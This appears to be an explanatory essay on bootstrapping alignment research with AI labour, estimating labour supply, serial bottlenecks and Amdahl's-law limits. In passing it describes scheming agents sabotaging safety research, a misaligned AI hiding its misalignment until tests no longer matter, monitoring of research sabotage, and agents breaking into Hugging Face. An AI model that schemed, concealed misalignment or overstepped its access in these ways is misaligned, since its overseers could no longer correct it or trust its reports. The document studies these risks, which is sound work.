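# How long a period of human-level AI would be needed to hand over alignment research

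## The plan to hand alignment research to AI, and the period it depends on

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, including when those systems are more capable than people. Much of current practice relies on human judgement. People, or AI models standing in for them, rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that rate well. This method weakens as models improve, because people cannot reliably rate work they cannot follow. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a research team on the problem, that existing techniques would not work for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep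 scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

Nobody knows how much alignment work remains, and the worry about leaving it to human researchers alone is mostly that they will be too slow. AI already contributes to the research that makes AI more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time rather than output, and people still set the priorities. But better systems speed up the research, which leads to still better systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that if safety work meanwhile depends on a small number of slow humans, they will probably run out of time, unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back for a long time. The proposed remedy is to use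 the same AI labour for alignment research.

### A minimal viable product for alignment

In 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, set out the idea of a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a term borrowed from software start-ups. Such a product would be an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

Leike thought people might not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, and that a complete solution might be beyond them. A system no smarter than the best human experts could still do a great deal, since it would work faster than a person and could try many ideas at once. People would still judge which ideas were promising, a task Leike considered easier. The system would not need to be fully aligned, because it could do useful research without access to the open internet and without telling its users everything it knew.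 According to Leike, alignment research in 2022 was short of talented people more than ideas, and automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress. The main drawback Leike named is that everyday alignment experiments are much like ordinary machine-learning work, so by the time AI contributes much to alignment, it may already be speeding up AI development in general.

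Carlsmith's restatement in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets a higher bar. It reserves the term "alignment MVP" for AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. The case for aiming at this is that building such an AI should be no harder than working out, without AI help, how to build an aligned superintelligence. People who could do the latter could therefore also build the AI researcher, and would then have fast and plentiful help with the remaining work. It may also be that people can build the AI researcher but can't get any further on their own. The argument doesn't establish how long the remaining work would take, and Carlsmith counts running out of time, even with such a system, among the serious ways to fail.

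Having an alignment MVP is different from a handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run the development of their successors and stop checking each step. With an alignment MVP, human evaluation could still matter. People might review results as they appear and step in only if they find a fault.

### How each system would help align the next

The plan looks circular, since a developer needs an aligned AI to learn how to align AI. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an introductory essay, compares the difficulty to starting a petrol engine. The pistons must be moving before the fuel will ignite, so an electric motor turns them first. In alignment bootstrapping, existing methods serve as the starter motor, and developers apply them to a system weak enough for people to evaluate. The approach helps only if aligning the automated researcher is easier than aligning superintelligence.

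*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a plan in which each AI agent helps align the next. Developers first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing aims they did not intend. Occasionally cheating on a test does not by itself make an agent a schemer. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to develop methods for aligning Agent 1 and to produce an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated estimate of P(Agent 1 is not scheming | evidence). If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each step in capability stays small enough for the older agent to do the research that the newer one requires. A scheming Agent 0 would undermine the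 whole process, because it could sabotage the research or hold back good work.

Humans do less of the work as the plan proceeds. At first, agents run experiments, generate test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the research directions and draw conclusions from the evidence. Later, the agents propose whole lines of research and draft the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body assessing the results of a grant.

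In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test of a single step, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours the weaker model tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The failures were narrow and of a kind that benchmarks already measure, and Anthropic did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training. The trial is therefore decent evidence that one step can work, but rather weak evidence that a long series of steps would.

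The trial also tested the more tractable kind of alignment research, empirical work, whose claims researchers can test by experiment on existing systems, for instance that a certain training method makes a model deceive less. People must judge conceptual alignment research mainly by argument, because no experiment or formal proof settles it. Whether good behaviour in today's model tells us much about a far more capable successor is partly a conceptual question, and every safety assessment in the chain depends on the answer. Carlsmith, who draws this distinction, would automate empirical research first and use it to help with conceptual research, since people have a better record of judging experiments than of judging arguments.

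OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of the plan, with different degrees of commitment. Pachocki includes building an automated AI researcher, and iterating with it on alignment, in the first of OpenAI's three main goals, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* repeated this two weeks later. Anthropic writes only that it "might want" Claude to align its stronger successors, once Claude is better at alignment research than the best humans. Google DeepMind is the least committed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that AI may take on more safety tasks if progress accelerates, but an AI that can do safety research is not their main target. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still call that paper the best account of their team's vision, though the team now also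 works on aligning near-future Gemini models in case those models come to drive AI research.

Introducing an interview with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra recorded in October 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that every major AI company had the same safety plan. This slightly oversimplifies Google DeepMind's position. He also said, more troublingly, that no company had committed to using a definite fraction of its AI labour for safety when the time came.

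### Where the period begins and ends

The human-level period begins when AI can do most alignment research about as well as good human researchers. It ends when AI becomes too capable for people to correct, after which an error in a safety assessment may be impossible to undo. Carlsmith calls a closely related zone the "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions in place.

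Developers' choices affect both when the period starts and when it ends. It starts sooner for a developer that has gathered the data and built the tools to get good alignment work out of its models. It ends later if security and monitoring improve, or if developers stop training more capable systems for a while. If developers can pause only for a limited time, Carlsmith would have them do so inside the zone, where AIs can work during the pause. He acknowledges the objection that others have good reason to doubt a developer that races ahead while promising to stop at the last moment.

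In capabilities research, researchers can soon tell from a benchmark whether a change has worked. Alignment research has no such signal, because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see what it does. AI may therefore automate capabilities research before it can do most alignment research, which would bring the end of the period closer before the period has properly begun.

The length of the period depends heavily on where it is taken to start, as OpenAI's milestones show. In September 2026 the company said it had reached the level of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Paul Christiano,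 who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, has given an estimate relevant to when the period would end. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that if AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough, the six months after its full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Christiano believes this would lead to superintelligence.

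If full automation comes on OpenAI's date and Christiano's fast case holds, superintelligence arrives around September 2028. That leaves 24 months for alignment research counting from the arrival of the AI intern, or six months counting from the arrival of the automated researcher.

The later start fits the definition better. At OpenAI, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in around the first half of 2026 involved at least one human intervention, so the agents were still some way short of doing most of the research. The other dates are uncertain too. Christiano thinks full automation could easily take from several months to several years, and calls the evidence on the feedback loop very uncertain. If going from full automation to superintelligence took 18 months, the six-month figure would triple. If it took six months but people lost the ability to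 correct AI halfway through, the figure would fall to three months.

Some people expect no usable period at all. On one view that Carlsmith describes, AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe for alignment until human labour has made radical progress. Carlsmith attributes a stronger form to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think this progress will need enhanced human researchers, and probably a sustained global pause while people learn how to produce them. If they are right, AI will become too dangerous to use before it becomes good enough to help, and slowing the growth of its capabilities does not help much. The disagreement is over whether an AI can be an expert at alignment research while people can still safely use it. Carlsmith thinks the chance of this is good enough, and long pauses hard enough to achieve, that giving up on AI labour now would be extremely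 foolish.

### Four quantities that people confuse

The human-level period is the calendar time between two levels of capability, whereas lead time is how long competitors would need to reach the leader's present level, and so how long the leader could pause without being overtaken. A lead lengthens the period only if the company uses it to pause. A company three months ahead might have a human-level period of two years, if progress is gradual for everyone. A company a year ahead might have a period of only six months, which it could in principle extend to eighteen by pausing partway through.

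The calendar time that the research needs is also different from the amount of labour it needs, measured in researcher-hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model has to teach a stronger one without reducing it to the weak model's level. The copies did 800 hours of research in five days, which would take one person 20 weeks at 40 hours a week. On a scale where 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full potential, the copies scored 0.97. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. Anthropic then tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company had tested only one idea and thinks the failure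 may reflect the limits of an early trial. Even with more copies, Anthropic could not have run that test until it had a method to try.

Large figures for AI research usually measure labour. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* quotes Leike's hope that automated researchers could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". It then considers a more modest case, in which a person needs 100 hours to write a paper but one hour to read and evaluate it. If people check every paper, research goes at most about 100 times faster, even if the AI writes instantly.

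Whether the plan can work in time depends on how the time required compares with the time available. The time available is the length of the period without any deliberate slowdown, plus whatever pause developers add, and lead time limits how much of a pause one developer can add alone. The time required has a floor:

time required ≥ the larger of (labour needed ÷ labour supplied per month) and (serial time)

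Serial time here means the calendar time taken by steps that cannot start until earlier ones finish. Running more copies of a model reduces the time needed for labour, but a training run still has to finish before anyone can study the resulting model. Serial time therefore sets a minimum for the period required, and checking the results and getting an organisation to act on them can make that period much longer.

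## How much research AI could do in one month

The labour AI could supply per month depends mostly on hardware and model speed, so it is the easiest part of the time requirement to estimate. Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a rough estimate in 2023. He considered a cautious developer, or group of developers, that keeps pace with its competitors until any further advance would carry a serious risk of AI taking over. The developer then stops making its AI more capable and uses all its hardware for alignment research, for as many months as it was ahead.

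### Finnveden's calculation

The chips used to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. In *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden imagined training a model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. At half the chips' peak speed, this comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. The scaling rule of the time called for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network), so the run could produce a model with about 11 trillion parameters. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so copies of the model on the same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens per second, or 20 million in Finnveden's rounded figure.

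To turn tokens into researchers, Finnveden supposed that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's time, and that ten parallel streams supply ten tokens each. If each stream runs at 50 tokens per second, its ten tokens take a fifth of a second, so the AI researcher thinks five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day, against a person's eight:

serial speed = (50 ÷ 10) × (24 ÷ 8) = 15

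In one calendar month, an AI researcher could do 15 months of sequential work. Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would provide the work of 15,000 researchers for 15 months.

On these assumptions, the number of researchers should be about three times Finnveden's figure of about 15,000. Each researcher uses ten streams at 50 tokens per second, or 500 tokens per second in total, so 20 million tokens per second is enough for 40,000 researchers (or 46,000 using the unrounded 23 million). Finnveden instead divides 23 million by 100 to get 230,000 seconds of research every second, then divides that by the serial speed of 15 to get about 15,000 researchers. But the 15 includes a factor of three for the shorter human working day that is missing from the 230,000. Applying the factor to both gives 46,000 researchers working 15 months each, or 690,000 researcher-months per month of lead, compared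 with 225,000 from the published figures.

A factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Finnveden admitted to having "more-or-less made up" the 100 tokens. The 50 tokens per second was a guess about well-optimised future models, made when large models managed 30 to 40, and the ten streams were a simplification. The estimate also depends heavily on the size of the training run. Finnveden got about 100 times as many researchers for a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation in four months instead of twelve.

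### The same sum with 2026 figures

*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled 3.4 million newer Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. They could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, and only 500 million with 128,000. The two lower rates are the relevant ones for research agents, which have to keep code and experiment logs in their input.

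If each newer chip counts as 2.53 H100s, OpenAI's fleet had about a fifth of the newer chips' combined computing power. It could have generated about 100 million tokens per second with long inputs and 1.2 billion with medium ones. These figures are generous for OpenAI's older chips, and a leading company's best model may well be more expensive to run than Kimi. Epoch AI assumed that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second, somewhat below Finnveden's guess.

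The table keeps Finnveden's ten streams and eight-hour human day, and supposes that the whole fleet does nothing but run AI researchers.

| Tokens per second of human research | Serial speed compared with a person | Researcher-months per month, long inputs | Researcher-months per month, medium inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5 times | 3 million | 36 million |
| 1,000 | about the same | 300,000 | 3.6 million |
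| 10,000 | about a tenth | 30,000 | 360,000 |

Needing more tokens for the same work reduces the speed of AI research as well as the amount. At 10,000 tokens, a step that takes a person one month takes an AI researcher more than nine months. Using more than ten streams would help only with work that can be done in parallel, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

The amount of AI hardware has grown since the end of 2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold during 2026, which would multiply every total in the table by the same factor.

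Some evidence supports the first row. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. That is 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work, so Finnveden's invented number was reasonable for this kind of task. The same analysis estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

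Alignment research is harder than most of those tasks, and AI may at first manage it only by brute force, as Finnveden expected. Tokens are so plentiful that AI could overtake people at research while each token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. The AI would compensate by thinking for longer, dividing problems among copies, or producing many solutions and keeping the best. If so, the human-level period would begin in the lower rows of the table and move up as models improved. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay on the electricity that AI labour would need, describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured, which seems right for alignment research.

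Spending gives a rough check that doesn't depend on tokens. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues put the cost of the nine-agent experiment described earlier at about $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A month of that spending would buy about 150 million agent-hours, or about 950,000 agent-months of 160 hours. However, the agents were training very small models, and experiments on large ones would cost far more.

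Experiments are also the main reason the table overstates what a company could do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that a leading company will be running about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power, and their experiments would use 35%. Six per cent of the table's first row is 180,000 to 2.2 million researcher-months per month.

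### Measuring the period in labour

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given an argument for measuring the period of human-level AI in labour rather than time. Better algorithms take more and more research to find, so getting from fully automated AI research to dangerous capability may take a great deal of AI labour. If it does, a company that gives safety a fixed share of its labour will also have done a great deal of safety research by then, even if only a few months have passed.

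With a share s for safety and the rest for capabilities, the relation is:

safety labour = capability labour × s ÷ (1 − s)

Greenblatt considered a 5% share for safety, or one unit of safety labour for every 19 of capability labour. If reaching dangerous capability takes 10 million researcher-months of capability work, safety gets about 530,000, whether the period lasts three months or three years. Faster AI workers shorten the period, but they speed up safety research in the same proportion. The argument assumes a fixed stock of hardware. If new chips do more than new ideas to make AI dangerous, the amount of capability research is a much weaker guide to how much safety research will get done.

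Greenblatt also guessed how much research would be enough, starting from AIs that people can trust with all safety work. He guessed that more than 100,000 of them working in parallel would each need the equivalent of 20 years to find an alignment method that keeps working as AI improves. They would have to finish before AI became three standard deviations more capable, where one standard deviation is the ordinary spread among human experts. At 40 times human speed, 20 years of work takes six months, and Greenblatt thought AI was about 65% likely to improve that much in less time. But the AIs would get faster along the way, perhaps three times as fast after one standard deviation and ten times after two. Including this speedup reduces Greenblatt's minimum to about 0.05 years, or 18 days. (If speed rises only as each level is reached, the total is nearer 40 days.) He estimated a roughly 80%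 chance that alignment research would keep up, using a model he described as badly oversimplified.

The 20-year figure is even less certain. Earlier in the same discussion, Greenblatt had given a million AIs working for 100 years each as an example of effort that would take alignment well beyond current techniques. A critic who doubted that any company could get that much work out of its AIs without slowing down pointed out that the new figure was 50 times smaller. Greenblatt replied that the difference was within the margin of error.

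Even the smaller figure amounts to 24 million researcher-months. If each second of research takes 100 tokens and inputs are long, 5% of OpenAI's 2025 fleet would need 13 years to supply it. But Greenblatt's example was set around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4 times a year. If OpenAI's fleet grew at that rate until the end of 2030, 5% of it would need 11 days, or almost three years if each second of research took 10,000 tokens. In the 11-day case, the amount of labour would no longer be the constraint, because 20 years of work that must be done in sequence would still take six months at 40 times human speed.

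### What share would go to safety

Greenblatt's 5% is close to Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic also cautioned that the percentage doesn't directly measure effort, because safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures. Safety's share of the labour could therefore be higher than 6%.

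It could also be lower during the period itself, when an hour of AI labour would be worth more to capabilities research than it is today. "Safety" also covers much besides alignment research. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), but that money pays for watching AI systems and might not fund any research on how to align the next one.

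Suppose a company runs its AI researchers on 6% of its computing power, as in the AI 2027 forecast, and alignment gets 6% of those researchers. With OpenAI's 2025 fleet, alignment would get between 11,000 and 130,000 researcher-months per month if each second of research takes 100 tokens, or between 1,100 and 13,000 if it takes 1,000. These are still large workforces by human standards, but far below the millions in the table.

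A company could give safety a larger share of its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company deliberately slows down by cutting capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, while using 51% to serve customers. If the remaining 29% all went to safety, safety would get about one and a half times as much compute as capabilities research. Anthropic's 6% implies about one-sixteenth as much. Finnveden's cautious developer is the extreme case, doing no capabilities research until competitors catch up.

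The source of the extra labour also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute to safety research adds the same amount whether it comes from customers or capability research, but only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities. That delay postpones benefits for customers and prolongs exposure to risk at each capability level. In Gan's baseline case, taking compute from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The size of these reductions depends on Gan's assumption about how much each unit of compute improves safety.

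### Why more labour may not mean more progress

Greenblatt's ratio doesn't show whether alignment can keep up unless we also know how much labour each field needs for a given step. With a 6% share, alignment keeps up only if making the next level of AI safe takes no more than about a sixteenth of the labour needed to build it. Greenblatt saw this comparison of returns as the key question but had no measurement of it.

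Another participant in the discussion suggested that the speeds of capabilities and alignment research are linked. If capabilities progress is slow because small experiments and theory are poor guides to large systems, the same obstacle will probably slow alignment research. That would make a slow takeoff (the passage from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence) less reassuring than it looks, and a fast one less alarming. Greenblatt mostly agreed, but said capabilities could advance quickly while alignment stayed hard if intelligence has a simple core that researchers can find largely from first principles.

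The best evidence on how AI labour affects progress comes from capabilities research. METR, which evaluates AI models, based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 11 weeks of access. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its research and development work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. A doubling of pace is a big effect, but far smaller than the thousandfold increases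 that token counts suggest. It is also weak evidence about alignment research, because it was measured on well-defined tasks.

Adding more workers can bring in few new ideas. When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own approaches to the weak-to-strong problem, the agents soon converged on a few, such as having a model train on its own answers. Nine agents that were each assigned a different starting direction improved faster and finished with a higher score. A million copies of one model could duplicate effort in the same way, and an estimate based on tokens would still count every copy as a researcher. Wen and colleagues also concluded that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures of success that agents can't exploit. If people have to design those measures or review each result, the supply of AI labour no longer limits how much research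 gets done.

Greenblatt estimates that before people can trust an AI with all safety work, AI assistance multiplies human research by modest factors, on average perhaps 2.5 in one year and 4 in the next, so two calendar years yield about six and a half years of work. The results also depend heavily on how the company directs the effort. With the same 5% of resources, Greenblatt put the risk of failing to reach a trustworthy AI at about 25% under ideal direction and about 70% if the company acted as companies probably would by default. Greenblatt later called part of the 70% too pessimistic but didn't give a new figure.

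## Steps that must follow one another

Running more copies can't shorten the six months in Greenblatt's example, because some steps in research have to wait for others. Researchers can't build on an idea until someone has had it. If they want to use the results of one experiment to choose the next, they have to wait for the first to finish. Developers can't test an alignment method on a more capable model until they have trained one.

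No number of engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell (2026) uses this example in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* to argue against the usual economic models of automated research, in which doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He proposes that useful research effort is limited to the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. Better software for managing teams of AI agents would raise the limit on coordination, but writing that software is also research that takes time. Hardly anyone has measured this limit.

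### Alignment work that divides and work that doesn't

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that serial time is the scarce resource in alignment. In his toy example, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of those come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four lines of work, each taking 25 years from start to finish. With enough people, the 900 person-years take five calendar years, but the whole project still takes 25. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the research, even if it gets all 900 of the divisible person-years done.

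Soares thought that many people can study how existing systems behave at the same time, but that work is hard to divide when it needs a theory of minds or the right concepts for thinking about them. He compared such work to general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thought required somebody to withdraw for years and rethink the subject. He also thought that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, which only a new generation of researchers replaces. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years would probably not be enough, however many people joined the field.

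This distinction is close to the one between empirical and conceptual alignment research, and the argument is only as strong as the case that alignment needs a lot of conceptual research. Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial work people do. Engineering is much easier to split into parallel tasks, as the speed of wartime technology programmes suggests. One reply to this objection was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody can specify it well enough to divide up the work.

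Another objection is that developers may not need a full theory to bootstrap alignment. It may be enough to have practical methods that work for AI slightly more capable than today's, and to use that AI to improve the methods before the next step. On this view, the 25-year lines of work might still be necessary, but AI would do most of the work.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up. The same formula works for research:

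speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster AI makes it. Without AI, a research programme might take 120 months. If AI does 80% of the work (f = 0.8) 100 times faster (s = 100), that part takes about one month. The other 20% still takes 24 months, so the whole programme takes about 25 months.

| Share of the work accelerated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
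|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34 months | 25 months | 24 months |
| 95% | 17 months | 7.1 months | 6 months |
| 99% | 13 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

When AI accelerates 80% of the work, increasing its speed from 100 times to infinite saves one month. Keeping the speed at 100 times but raising the accelerated share to 95% saves about 18 months. Once AI is fast, the length of the programme depends almost entirely on the work it doesn't accelerate. Nobody has measured the accelerated share for alignment research. At 100 times the speed, the programme would take seven months if that share were 95% and ten weeks if it were 99%.

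A planning exercise at METR suggests what the slow part might contain. Kwa (2026) had three METR researchers work through two simulated days as if they had AI that could do tasks taking a skilled person about 200 hours. Most of them estimated that they got three to five times as much done as with the AI of February 2026. Kwa then sketched a future project to study whether AI models can sabotage research while another system monitors them. The project would take about 42 days, including only about eight hours of the agents' own work. The agents would write the test environment in three hours, a job that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. But running the tests on public models would take five days, fine-tuning some of those models ten, getting access to an unreleased model ten, and waiting for the company that made it to review the findings fourteen. Some of these waits overlap.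 Agents working twice as fast would shorten the six-week project by about four hours.

The schedule is a rough sketch, and two of the longest waits are for other organisations rather than machines. Kwa expects people to adapt. They could start long experiments before knowing whether they need them, or run several projects at once. A colleague, Tom Cunningham, suggested having agents predict experimental results and reviewers' comments so that work can continue before the real ones arrive. Good predictions would let some serial steps run in parallel, but wrong ones would lead to wasted work.

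### How forecasting models treat the slow part

Kwa also built a forecasting model, published in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It is deliberately cautious in assuming that AI automates a growing share of AI research but never all of it, and that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. It also assumes that automated tasks are too fast to hold up the rest, so Amdahl's law reduces to 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the share of research automated. For January 2026, the model puts f between 25% and 50%, which makes research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. In the median simulation, f reaches 99% in 2032, when labour is 100 times as productive.

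Research output rises much less than that, because labour has steeply diminishing returns in the model. Kwa's ranges imply that output grows as labour raised to a power between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. With computing power held fixed, 100 times the labour therefore produces only about 1.6 to 5 times the research. METR explains that the parallel labour added by automation doesn't translate well into serial labour. The simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, but only with rapid growth in computing power.

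The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, says its own model may have missed some serial steps. Its 2026 update divides takeoff into stages. The first stage begins with an "automated coder", when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. It ends with "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One of the three authors reasoned that real AI research has more steps than any simple model includes, and gave a 25% probability to this stage having a six-month minimum. The minimum therefore applies in a quarter of that author's simulations, even if the model's equations produce a shorter time.

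The six-month figure is a judgement, but there is good reason to suspect that forecasts leave out steps. Until recently, new algorithms in the AI Futures Project's model could improve AI without any time spent training a system that used them. Adding the training runs slowed the modelled takeoff somewhat. If careful forecasters could leave out something as obvious as training, they have probably left out other steps too. This is partly good news for alignment, because a minimum takeoff time also tends to lengthen the period of human-level AI.

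### Why delays might add up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment could lose time at many points on the path to superintelligence. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said there might be several changes of paradigm, each with several training runs and many adjustments to the training method. He expects that developers will have to halt and reassess more than once, and perhaps abandon a run and start again with a different architecture. Each halt might be short, but together they would take longer than people expect when they think about fixing one fault at a time.

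Safety measures also take time. Kokotajlo compares them to seat belts and airbags, which make a car cost more. If aligning a model takes extra computing power, for example, the training run may have to last longer. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence while going as fast as possible.

Rodriguez asked why developers couldn't repair problems as they appear, as OpenAI would presumably do after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo answered that some failures stay hidden. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on tests to find out quickly whether a repair has worked. They may discover a fault several steps after it arose and then have to redo everything since.

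Kokotajlo added that most things take more than three months, and that he would expect this problem to take more than a year. This is the weakest of the arguments, since it relies on the history of people working at human speed. The argument about restarts is better, but it depends on how many restarts are needed, which nobody knows. If a training run takes three months, two restarts add six months and six add a year and a half.

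### How far faster thinking shortens serial work

The ten-year example assumes that the slow part goes at human speed, but it could go faster if AI did that part too. This point came up in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an April 2025 post that used the law to question forecasts of a very fast takeoff. One participant imagined AI research as 200 activities, with AI vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and not much better at the remaining ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. The reply was that an AI only as good as a person at those ten might still think 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit to 3,000 times.

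The same reply applies to Soares's 25-year lines of work. They take seven and a half months at 40 times human speed, and three months at 100 times, the speed Kokotajlo has in mind for human-level AI researchers. But the speed depends on how much text AI must generate to match a second of human thought. If it takes 100 tokens, Finnveden's assumptions give an AI researcher about ten times human speed, and the work takes two and a half years. If it takes 1,000 tokens, the AI is no faster than a person, and the work still takes 25 years.

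So the serial work that Soares worried about most may be the easiest to compress, because it is mainly thinking. Compressing it requires AI that is good at conceptual research. AI has solved long-open mathematical problems, which is encouraging, but those problems were precisely stated and most alignment problems aren't. Soares's point about new generations also matters, because copies of one model share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. He expects developers to learn eventually how to make their AI researchers more varied than a human team, but they are currently much less varied.

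Faster thinking does not shorten the time spent waiting for experiments and training runs. In the ten-year programme described earlier, AI does 80% of the work at 100 times the speed, which leaves 24 months of other work. If that work is all human thought, and AI takes it over at 30 times the speed, the whole programme takes less than two months. If half of the 24 months is waiting, the programme takes more than 13 months. Whether a short human-level period could be enough therefore depends a good deal on how much waiting alignment research involves.

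### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers who think quickly will have more ideas than they have chips to test them on. They could think harder about which experiments to run, so that they learn more from each one. Economists measure how well this works by the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and if it is zero, more thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

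*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee, and the estimate was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that only the number of experiments near the size of the largest models counts. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, and under this assumption the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

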